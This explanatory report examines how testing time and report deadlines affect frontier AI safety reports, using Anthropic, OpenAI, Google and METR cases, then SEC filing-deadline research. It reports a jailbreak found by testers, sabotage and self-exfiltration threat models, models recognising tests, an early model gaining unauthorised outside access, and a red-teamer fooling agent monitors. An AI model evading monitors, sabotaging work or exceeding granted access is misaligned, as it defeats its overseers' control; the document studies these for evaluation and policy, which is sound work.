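Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. Evaluators can run existing question sets and try basic ways of getting round a model's refusals, but they usually can't design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that broke. Charnock and colleagues base this on earlier research and discussions with experts. They didn't compare short and long tests of the same model, which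 would be much stronger evidence.

Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before the launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time.

Charnock and colleagues note that longer access can delay a launch and takes up the developer's staff time. A model can change a lot in 20 business days, so a company has to choose between a long test of an early version and a short test of the final one, unless it is willing to leave the final version unchanged for a month.

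By July 2026 some testers were telling Axios that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Such a cap can limit testing as much as a short deadline. For example, an evaluator who wants to give a model 50 attempts at each of 200 tasks needs 10,000 runs. If four testers share a connection that allows 2,000 runs a day, each gets 500, and the work takes 20 days. In one week the evaluator can manage only 17 attempts per task. If the model succeeds on 5% of attempts at a task, the chance of seeing at least one success falls from about 92% to 58%.

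Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and restricted access because companies give access voluntarily. Evaluators have to maintain a company's goodwill, so they can't easily insist on another week. If he is right, testing could stay short even without much competition or any reporting deadline.

Outside testers may also be unable to check whether a company has fixed the problems they found. Before the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that lets users bypass a model's safeguards, with six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testing had confirmed the fix for the serious cyber cases. But the institute couldn't run the tests to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer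 didn't attribute this to a lack of time, so the case is better evidence of how little power outside testers have than of a rushed schedule.

### Time to think about the results

The time a company has to consider its test results before launch is separate from the time it spends running the tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, with advice from 23 experts. Under one of its criteria, a capability report should state how long the relevant teams had to consider the results before deployment. A report earns half a point for any statement about this time and a full point for a rough figure, such as a number of days or a range of dates.

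McCaslin and colleagues regard having only a few hours or days to consider test results before release as a sign of a hurried approach. In their sample answer, an imaginary company finishes its tests on December 23, gives its evaluation team two weeks in January to discuss them, and releases the model on January 25, 33 days after testing ended.

Real gaps have been much shorter, at least for outside results. METR finished testing o1-preview on September 9, 2024, and OpenAI launched it three days later. For GPT-5, METR shared preliminary results six days before launch. The UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, ending about four days before launch. The companies may have finished their own tests earlier, and they could discuss early findings while outside testing was still under way. But a few days is very little time to investigate a surprising result, rerun the test and change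 the launch plan.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven by none. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a clear account of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

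OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. When the organisation that wrote the test later ran the harder version, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but a reader could easily have missed that the test was too easy to separate the two models. The harder format was recommended only after OpenAI published its report, so a few more days of testing before launch might not have helped.

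Several of the other gaps would have taken little time to fill. Reed and colleagues note that companies could often have copied missing details, such as the number of questions or human experts' scores, from the papers that introduced the tests. A team might leave these out because it was rushed or because it didn't think anyone would want them. The companies may also have held back example questions and elicitation methods to avoid helping attackers or competitors.

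OpenAI published a more recent report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the model's release day, September 3, and revised it within weeks. The report's alignment section covers whether the model respects restrictions and is honest with users. On September 9, OpenAI expanded that section's discussion of limitations, adding that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On September 22, it corrected health scores that a configuration error had affected. With another three weeks, OpenAI could perhaps have included these changes in the first version, though some corrections happen only because outsiders read a report and ask questions. The launch does not seem to have prevented new testing altogether, since OpenAI built several of the alignment tests after it finished training the model.

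### Competition or the deadline?

Short tests and release-day reports often occur together, but that doesn't show that the reports cause the short tests. A company racing a rival would want to launch quickly even if it never had to publish anything.

Competition shortens the whole period between having a testable model and launching it. If a report is due on release day, the company only has to spend the last days of that period writing it, unless it delays the launch.

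The dates above put a rough limit on how much testing time outside testers could have lost to a release-day report. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before launch, so a later report could have given it at most three more days before customers got the model. That would still have been a useful gain, since METR had only six days. For GPT-5, the limit is about six days on top of three weeks. Even with a later report, the company would still need part of that gap to consider the results. Testers inside a company could lose more time if they also write the report.

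GPT-4o is the clearest case of testing being rushed without a release-day report. OpenAI's system card describes outside testing that continued until late June, so the company must have published the card at least six weeks after the May launch. Testers were still rushed, because OpenAI had promised to test the model before release and its leaders had fixed the date. The o1 case better supports critics of release-day reports, since Roon blamed the outdated results partly on the number of system cards OpenAI had to write.

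METR's access to OpenAI's models also varied while the company's reporting practice stayed the same. METR had one week with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer, and OpenAI published a system card at launch both times. Something other than the reporting date must explain most of that difference, possibly how important OpenAI thought each model was, how close its competitors were, or how much it had learned from earlier complaints.

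Researchers could test whether the deadline shortens testing by comparing companies that SB 53 affected differently when it took effect in January 2026. Comparing only testing times before and after that date would be misleading, because competition, automation and the models themselves also changed. The law changed little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which usually published reports at launch already, but it changed more for companies that had published late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or not at all. If the deadline shortens testing, testing times should have fallen more at those companies after January 2026 than at OpenAI and Anthropic. If they fell by about the same amount everywhere, competition or automation is a better explanation.

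The table has too few figures to show how the law affected testing time. Only two of the models came out after the law took effect, and both are from companies that already published reports at launch. The closest comparison covers just two testers and two models, Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The UK institute's time fell from eight days to three working days, while its American counterpart had a week both times.

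Researchers could also test the effect of competition directly by checking whether the same company gives testers less time when a rival has just launched a model. The reporting rule would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't explain any difference. For either study, they would need four dates for each model: when a near-final version was ready, when testing began, when testing ended, and when the company launched the model. Companies always disclose the launch date, but they don't have to publish the other three.

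## Are AI safety reports more rigorous when they come later?

AI companies have published some capability reports on release day and others weeks or months later. The later reports are generally better argued, with one clear exception from Google. But most of them also had outside reviewers, more company data and a different purpose, any of which could improve a report regardless of when it was published.

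### What critics found in release-day reports

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He found that the companies published test scores and reassuring conclusions but mostly didn't explain how they drew the conclusions from the scores.

OpenAI, for example, gave results from four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy, and it matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It didn't say why those scores showed that o3 hadn't reached that point, or what scores would have shown that it had. On hacking, OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges without using the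 internet, and OpenAI again didn't say what result would have worried it.

Anthropic's report on Claude 4 had a similar problem. In its report on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had written that one set of biology questions had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it wrote that its models scored below the threshold on the same questions but left out the warning.

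Stein-Perlman also thought that poor elicitation led companies to underestimate their models. On one group of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman admitted he had cherry-picked these cases because companies disclose too little for anyone to check elicitation systematically.

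A later deadline would help with some of this, because another month would give testers more time to improve elicitation. But Stein-Perlman thought explaining the results "should be easy", and a company that leaves out a one-paragraph explanation on release day may well leave it out a month later too.

Greenblatt had similar complaints about the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The model did so well on most of the automated tests of research ability that Anthropic had to rely on a survey of its own employees. Anthropic would treat the model as below the threshold if most employees thought it couldn't do a junior researcher's job and most thought it sped up their work less than threefold. Greenblatt objected that if even a quarter of the staff thought the model could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a real chance that it could. Anthropic gave no threshold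 for hacking. On biological weapons, it relied mainly on a text-based trial of how much the model helped people, and the result was very close to the limit.

He still agreed with nearly all of Anthropic's conclusions, largely for reasons that weren't in the system card. He assumed that Opus 4.5 was a fairly modest step up from earlier models, and he knew METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. He would have been much less sure with only the system card.

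One of Greenblatt's suggestions does require time. He wanted employees to have used the model for more than a week or two before they answered the survey. A company that finishes a model ten days before launch can't do that by release day, but it easily could for a report due 30 days later. He also wanted the exact survey questions published, which would take almost no time.

Some mistakes in release-day reports look like the result of haste. The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation attributed to the new model that actually came from Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of an outside group's findings, which did not match the latest version of that group's report. These are small errors in a very long document, and another week of checking would probably have caught them.

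Outside testers who publish on release day can often draw only modest conclusions. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and a more open-ended research task. The model did so well that METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities and wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so. METR judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

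Three months later, METR had much more evidence for its review of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member, and ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026). METR again published its summary on release day, so the improvement in evidence came from Anthropic sharing more rather than from a later review. Anthropic could edit METR's text before METR approved the final version, which makes the summary less independent.

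### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that extra time is not enough to produce a good report. Google made the model available to the public on March 25, 2025, and published the report about three weeks later. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) called it "light on details".

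Google's evidence on weapons was also thin. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the main bottlenecks in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, Google mentioned open-ended testing by experts but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests. It gave no human scores for comparison and did not say what result would have led it to a different conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic had published more on release day.

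Google's reporting on the model seems to have improved later, and by October 2025 Reed and colleagues counted its report among the three most detailed available. Still, the first version shows that a delay can achieve little. Google had three more weeks than a release-day rule would have allowed, but the report contained little information for outsiders. Customers were already using the model while outsiders waited for it.

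This was not a fair test of a lagged deadline, because Google had no deadline. A company that knows its report is due on day 30 may plan for it, while one with no due date may give the work to whoever is free.

### Five months on Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of a slow report. It covers whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its owners' work or otherwise act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the model with a system card on May 22, 2025, and published this separate report on October 28, 159 days later.

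Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft on August 20, 90 days after the release, and the reviews and revisions took about ten more weeks. An internal team that looks for holes in the company's safety arguments wrote one review, and METR wrote the other. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts and asked it whether the redactions in the public version were justified. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also received written answers to its questions and interviewed staff. It had more access than in any previous evaluation, and it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

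The report is about 70 pages long and is structured very differently from a system card. Anthropic made three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, bad at covering its tracks, and unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals. It then went through nine ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code or copying itself to outside computers. For each, it explained how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, and the company's chances of catching the model. Readers who disagreed could see which step to dispute, which Stein-Perlman had found they could not do with the release-day reports.

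Little of this depended on the extra five months. Much of the evidence for the first claim came from the system card, which Anthropic had published in May. Anthropic also left out most of what it had learned from the public's use of Opus 4, because it wanted an argument that would also apply to later models of similar ability. This excluded most of the new evidence that a late report can draw on. Anthropic was still not "highly confident" in its elicitation on the tests of sabotage ability, and thought that better prompts might noticeably raise the scores.

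The delay also made the report less current. While reviewers were working on it, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and decided that the report's conclusions covered neither, so it needed a new report by the time outsiders could read the one on Opus 4. The newer models had also shown signs of recognising when they were being tested, which suggested that the methods behind the Opus 4 report might soon stop working.

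### The same kind of report, much sooner

Anthropic has since produced similar reports much sooner after release, cutting the delay from 159 days to none in less than six months. Its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 is dated February 11, 2026, six days after the model's release. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated April 7, the same day as the system card. The update, too, sets out specific routes to harm, the evidence about the model's training and abilities, and the reasoning that connects them.

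A long, structured safety argument therefore doesn't have to come out late. The first one probably took so long because its authors had to invent the format, and they could reuse much of it for the next model. Mythos Preview was an easier case because Anthropic was giving it only to selected partners and may have had more control over the date than in an ordinary launch. Publishing the argument on the same day as the release also doesn't show that it was as good as one that reviewers had for ten weeks.

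METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the Opus 4.6 report, benefited from coming later. METR published it on March 12, 29 days after the date on Anthropic's report and five weeks after the model's release. The reviewers say they had access to five passages removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to about two dozen questions. METR was also more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for several weeks without a major incident, which was evidence no one could have had on release day.

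A few weeks without a visible incident are weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of causing a visible incident each week, independently of the other weeks. The chance of five quiet weeks is then (1 − *p*)^5, which drops below 5% only if *p* is above about 45%. By the usual 95% standard, five quiet weeks therefore rule out only a model that causes an incident nearly every other week or more often. Ruling out a 1% weekly chance would take almost 300 quiet weeks. Public use is more informative about small, frequent failures, because they have many opportunities to appear in millions of conversations.

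People can also fail to notice incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January 2026. Anthropic had told the model that its hacking test was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic didn't find this incident until August, so neither METR's reviewers in March nor Anthropic's own authors could have known about it.

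Anthropic's disclosures about these incidents also show what a quick first report can miss. On July 30 it described three incidents after searching about 141,000 records of model activity, using a fast method because it wanted to tell the public soon. In August, staff found a fourth incident in a set of records the search had missed. They noticed the set because they were gathering records for an outside review by METR, rather than because more time had passed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious, and published a fuller account on September 9. If it had waited until then to publish anything, the public would have learned about the first three incidents 41 days later.

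### What METR found in Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

According to GovAI, Anthropic's scheduled risk reports go further than system cards because the company has to assess overall risk and explain why it went ahead with a model. METR reviewed parts of the February and August reports and found problems in each that Anthropic's own process had missed.

The February report's section on automated research relied heavily on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because few people answered, the answer options were coarse and the wording could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR pointed out that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. Greenblatt had found much the same weakness in the Opus 4.5 system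 card, so taking the report off the launch schedule had not fixed it.

METR's outside review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), drew on non-public material from Anthropic and led to changes. METR published the original review on May 8, about ten weeks after the risk report, along with an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. A careful reader could have questioned the survey's size, but an outsider with only the public report might never have learned about the miscounted answer.

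The 186-page August report came out on the 14th, about nine weeks after Mythos 5. Anthropic organised its case on misalignment around eight numbered claims. In a section on limitations, it acknowledged that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a case in which unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring.

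METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

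METR had much more access for the section on automated research, because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. Five months earlier, with 38 software tasks and little inside information, METR could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. The two findings aren't directly comparable, since the August report also covered the stronger Model 2 and the threshold is Anthropic's own. Even so, the later review gave the public a more specific warning.

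The public could check very little of the evidence. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative because it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its overall conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. With more access, METR could judge the risk better, but readers had to take more of that judgement on trust.

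These reviews were also slow. METR published them on October 20 and November 5, 67 and 83 days after the August report. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days only for a full external review, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested, so METR may not have missed any formal deadline. METR's warning that the July models might have crossed the threshold came 113 days after the date the report described. Meanwhile, METR had published its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, and on September 22 it published one of Opus 5.5, another new Anthropic model, according to *Updates*, METR's dated list of its work.

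METR's five reviews of Anthropic's work took 29, 67, 69, about 73 and 83 days, counting from the finished draft of the Opus 4 pilot and from the date of each later report. If these times are typical, a report due 30 days after release would usually come out before an outside reviewer could finish a thorough review. A 30-day deadline could give the company time for better tests and clearer writing, but a law that also required a published outside review would probably need to allow about ten weeks for it, or make companies bring in reviewers before release.

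### A report tied to no release

METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) to cover a period instead of a model. The report assessed what AI agents could do inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Its main question was whether AI agents might deliberately set themselves up to run without their company's knowledge or control. METR published the results on May 19, 64 days after the period ended.

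The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning, and see non-public evidence about how the companies controlled them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public facts METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its conclusions. METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work.

A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for serious misbehaviour. In a progress report, METR (2026) described how the researcher, acting as a hostile AI model would, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat.

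A company would struggle to include an assessment like METR's in a system card, however much time it had, because the monitoring protects the company from all its internal models at once and its staff can't compare private data from four competing companies. METR needed several weeks and unusual access, but it did not need to wait for a particular launch.

### Time, outside review or a different brief?

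| Report | When it appeared | METR's access | What readers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first report | About 3 weeks after release | No METR review | Little at first |
| Opus 4 pilot report | 159 days after release | Full drafts, written answers, interviews | One argument covering nine routes to catastrophe |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 6 days after release; review at 35 days | Removed passages, internal review, answers to questions | A similar argument, checked against weeks of public use |
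| February 2026 risk report | Same month as Opus 4.6; review about 10 weeks later | Some non-public material | Overall risk assessment; corrections to the survey |
| Mythos Preview risk update | Same day as the system card | No METR review | A similar argument, before most people could use the model |
| Frontier Risk Report | 64 days after its assessment period | Internal models and private data at four companies | A comparison of risks inside companies |
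| August 2026 risk report | About 9 weeks after Mythos 5; reviews at 67 and 83 days | Internal report for one review; extensive private data for the other | Higher risk estimate; warning about the research threshold |

The reasoning probably improved mostly because the reports had a different purpose. Anthropic produced a complete argument about risk each time it set out to make one, whether it published five months after release, six days after, or on release day. Google's conventional report came three weeks late and did not contain such an argument. A law requiring companies to explain how their results support their conclusions might therefore improve reports more than a law that only moved the deadline.

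Most of the corrections resulted from outside review. METR's reviewers caught the miscounted survey answer and questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below its threshold, and Anthropic found the fourth cybersecurity incident while preparing to share records with METR. Reviewers need time, so a later deadline helps if companies use the extra weeks for review. Google took the extra weeks for its first report and still published very little.

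Time by itself contributes less to rigor, but some evidence takes time to emerge. Employees can form a better opinion of a model after using it for a month, outside researchers can publish their own tests, and incidents can come to light. A short update after release could cover all three without delaying the first report.

These are only judgements about a handful of cases, and nobody has scored the early and late reports blind against the same standard. Five of the reports in the table are Anthropic's, and all five of METR's reviews concern Anthropic. Anthropic volunteered for the pilot, chose METR as its reviewer and, in at least one case, kept the right to block publication. Companies that expect an unfavourable review can choose not to ask for one. METR every time accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about the level of risk, so these cases can't show what would happen if a reviewer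 decided, two months after launch, that a model already in wide use was too dangerous.

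## What happened when the deadlines for annual and quarterly company reports were cut?

Company accounts provide a much larger test of deadlines than the few AI reports. After the SEC shortened the annual-report deadline for thousands of companies in the 2000s, accounting researchers looked for late filings, errors and other signs of rushed work. They found little harm at the largest companies and a temporary rise in errors at middle-sized ones. But the companies with shorter deadlines also had to start a new kind of audit in those years, so the two effects are hard to separate.

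### The proposal and its critics

From 1970 to 2002, US public companies had 90 days after the end of their financial year to file annual reports (10-Ks) and 45 days after the end of a quarter to file quarterly reports (10-Qs). In April 2002 the SEC proposed cutting these deadlines to 60 and 30 days for companies that had been reporting for at least a year and had a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) of at least $75 million. Nearly half of all publicly traded companies didn't meet these conditions and would keep the old deadlines.

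In its final rule, *Acceleration of Periodic Report Filing Dates and Disclosure Concerning Website Access* (2002), the SEC argued that information loses value to investors as it ages. Technology had made figures easier to gather and publish since 1970. Many companies also announced their profits in press releases well before they filed, which suggested that they had already done much of the work. An earlier annual report (Form 10-K) would let investors check those press releases sooner against fuller, audited figures.

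Of the 302 commenters who addressed the deadlines, 20 supported the plan, mainly investors and analysts. The other 282 objected. They were mainly companies, business associations, law firms and accounting firms, many of which would have to do the extra work. The SEC remarked that the objectors generally hadn't considered what readers of the reports would gain. Of the objectors, 129 opposed any cut and 153 thought the SEC was cutting too much or too fast.

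Objectors most often feared that reports would become less accurate. Most companies closed their books, then wrote the press release, and only then turned to the full report with its footnotes and management's discussion of the results. Better computers had made it faster to produce the figures, but businesses had grown more complicated and the rules required more disclosure. Objectors expected boards and auditors to have less time to question a draft, and companies to rely more on estimates and stock phrases. Some predicted more restatements.

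One professional association reported that two-thirds of its survey respondents expected less precise figures. In a survey about costs, 45% of respondents said they would have to hire more staff. These forecasts are weak evidence of what would happen because they came from people with an interest in keeping the old deadlines, but they were specific enough for researchers to check later.

Some commenters suggested that a report should be due a set time after the company announced its profits. The SEC rejected this, partly because companies could then gain time by delaying the announcement. An AI company whose report is due on release day can similarly gain time by delaying the release.

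### From one proposal to three deadlines

The SEC adopted the rule in September 2002 with a slower timetable. The deadlines would stay the same for the first year. The 10-K deadline would then fall to 75 days for financial years ending on or after December 15, 2003, and to 60 days a year later. The 10-Q deadline would fall to 40 days and then to 35, instead of the proposed 30.

The SEC delayed the final cut to the deadlines more than once. In November 2004 it postponed the cut for a year so that companies and auditors could concentrate on the new audits, according to the SEC's *Temporary Postponement of the Final Phase-In Period* (2004). Investors would wait up to 15 days longer for an annual report and five days longer for a quarterly one than under the original timetable. Companies, accountants, business associations and law firms sent 41 comment letters, and none of the writers thought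 the wait would hurt investors much. Some expected the SEC's expanded 8-K rules to keep investors informed in the meantime.

In December 2005 the SEC dropped the last planned cut in filing deadlines for most companies. Its *Revisions to Accelerated Filer Definition and Accelerated Deadlines for Filing Periodic Reports* (2005) required only companies with a public float of $700 million or more, called large accelerated filers, to file a 10-K within 60 days, and gave them an extra year to prepare. Smaller accelerated filers kept their 75-day deadline, and the 10-Q deadline stayed at 40 days for both groups. Most of the 46 comment letters had asked the SEC to drop the cut for the largest companies too.

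The table shows the 10-K deadlines for companies whose financial year ends in December.

| Financial year | Small companies (float under $75 million) | Middle-sized companies ($75 million to $700 million) | Largest companies ($700 million or more) | Who needed the new internal-control audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days | Nobody |
| 2003 | 90 days | 75 days | 75 days | Nobody |
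| 2004 | 90 days | 75 days | 75 days | Middle-sized and largest |
| 2005 | 90 days | 75 days | 75 days | Middle-sized and largest |
| 2006 | 90 days | 75 days | 60 days | Middle-sized and largest |

A company that can't file on time can submit a notice, Form 12b-25, and automatically get 15 more days for an annual report or five more for a quarterly one. After the first cut, a middle-sized company could still take its old 90 days for the annual report, but it had to admit publicly that it was late and give a reason.

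### A new audit in the same years

An internal control is a routine that keeps errors out of the accounts, such as having a second person approve each payment. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals, required managers to assess whether these controls worked and auditors to give their own opinion. Accelerated filers had to comply from financial years ending on or after November 15, 2004. A serious gap in the controls is called a material weakness.

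The new audits took up time that staff and auditors could have spent on the accounts themselves, which could lower the quality of the accounts, but they also gave companies a better chance of preventing and finding errors. According to a remark quoted by Compliance Week, the burdens "were not contemplated when the accelerated filings deadlines were introduced".

Comparing middle-sized companies with small ones after November 2004 therefore captures the effects of the deadline and the new audit together. The 2003 financial year avoids this, because the 75-day deadline was already in force and the audits hadn't begun. The comparison is still imperfect, because many middle-sized companies were probably preparing for the audits while they wrote their 2003 reports, whereas small companies had longer to prepare. Until late February 2004, the SEC intended the audits to start with financial years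 ending on or after June 15 of that year.

The 2006 change also avoids the problem, because the largest and the middle-sized companies both had internal-control audits by then and only the largest got a shorter deadline. But the largest companies have the most money and staff, so a finding that they coped with 60 days is weak evidence of how a company worth $100 million would have done.

Comparisons with small companies may also understate the harm from the shorter deadline. *Unexpected Consequences*, a study of companies whose deadline didn't change, found that some of them suffered because their auditors were busy elsewhere.

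### How researchers measure the quality of accounts

Restatements are the most direct sign of bad accounts, because the company admits the error. But researchers only see the errors that somebody finds. Suppose 10% of companies publish materially wrong accounts each year and 30% of those eventually get caught, so 3% of companies restate. If better checks raise the share caught to 50%, restatements rise to 5%, although the accounts are no worse. Internal-control audits could easily have had this effect.

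Restatements also come late. A company that records sales too early from 2003 to 2005 might correct all three years at once in 2006. To connect the error with a change in the rules, researchers have to find the year it first entered the accounts. They call the error in that first year an originating misstatement.

Discretionary accruals can pick up problems that nobody has admitted. A company's profit differs from the cash it takes in because accountants also count things like unpaid bills and the wear on machinery. These differences are called accruals, and many depend on managers' estimates. In a common type of model, researchers use data from similar companies to predict what a company's accruals should be:

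expected accruals = *a* × (change in sales) + *b* × (property and equipment)

Accruals that the formula doesn't explain count as discretionary. For example, a company with $50 million in profit and $38 million in cash from its operations has accruals of $12 million. If the formula predicts $4 million, the other $8 million is discretionary, or 2% of assets for a company with $400 million in assets. Researchers treat large positive or negative values as a sign of poor accounts. But unusual business can produce the same result. A company that wins a huge order in December and hasn't been paid by the end of the year will look suspicious even if its accounts are perfect.

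Other researchers study how share prices move when a report comes out. They subtract the average return of similar companies from the company's own return and treat the remainder as the market's response to the report. A larger response can mean that the report is more useful, but it can also mean that investors had less time to learn the same facts elsewhere, which would be true of any earlier report, whatever its quality. This method also can't detect errors that investors haven't noticed.

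Late filings are much easier to count, but they show only whether companies could meet the deadline, not how accurate the on-time reports were.

### Did more companies file late?

In *Did Accelerated Filing Requirements and SOX Section 404 Affect the Timeliness…*, Impink, Lubberink and colleagues (2012) examined 38,414 annual reports from companies on the three main US stock exchanges for financial years from 1999 to 2006. Companies filed 3,419 (9%) of them late. The researchers counted a report as late if it missed its original due date, even if the company had asked for more time.

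| Financial year | All companies, late | Accelerated filers, late | Accelerated filers without a material weakness, late | Accelerated filers with a material weakness, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 8% | No such deadline yet | Not yet reported | Not yet reported |
| 2003 | 7% | 4% | Not yet reported | Not yet reported |
| 2004 | 14% | 13% | 6% | 52% |
| 2005 | 11% | 9% | 4% | 52% |
| 2006 | 7% | 7% | 4% | 48% |

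Late filing fell slightly in 2003, when the deadline dropped from 90 to 75 days, and doubled in 2004, when the deadline stayed the same and the internal-control audits began. The shorter deadline can't have caused that increase by itself. It may have contributed, since companies would have had more time for the new audits under the old deadline, and the SEC was worried enough about the combination to postpone the next cut.

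In 2004, companies with a material weakness made up about 12% of accelerated filers but about 60% of those that filed their reports late (262 of 440). The internal-control audits seem to have caused little delay at the other accelerated filers.

Raw percentages can mislead because accelerated filers are larger than other companies, and large companies file late less often. Impink and colleagues therefore ran a regression on 34,191 reports from companies that had filed on time the year before, controlling for size, debt, losses, mergers, a change of auditor and other likely causes of delay. The 2003 deadline was associated with about 20% higher odds of filing late, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Even if the estimate were exact, a company's chance of filing late would rise only from 4% to slightly under 5%, for example.

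The estimate for the 60-day deadline in 2006 depends on whether the regression accounts for a stock-option scandal that year. Without that adjustment, the largest companies had about 73% higher odds of becoming late, a statistically significant increase. Newspapers and investigators were then uncovering companies that had backdated their executives' stock options, which made the options more valuable. Impink and colleagues matched 73 accused companies to their sample, 36 of them large accelerated filers, and found that the accused companies had about 24 times the odds of becoming late. After the researchers accounted for these companies, the increase associated with the deadline fell to 37% and was no longer significant.

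This correction is reasonable, since a company in the middle of an investigation would probably have filed late under any deadline. But both remaining estimates are positive, so the study leaves open a modest increase in late filing, though it makes a large one unlikely.

According to Impink and colleagues, an earlier working paper by Bryant-Kutcher and colleagues (2007) did find that the 75-day deadline was associated with more late filing, mostly at companies with weak internal controls. Impink and colleagues objected that the sample of 103 late companies in 2002 and 2003 was small, and that the paper identified late companies from the notices they filed. The share of late companies that filed a notice fell from 96% in 2002 to 89% in 2003. The objection to using notices is fair, but this fall would by itself hide some late filing in 2003 and make an increase harder to see. The two studies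 agree that weak controls were behind much of the lateness.

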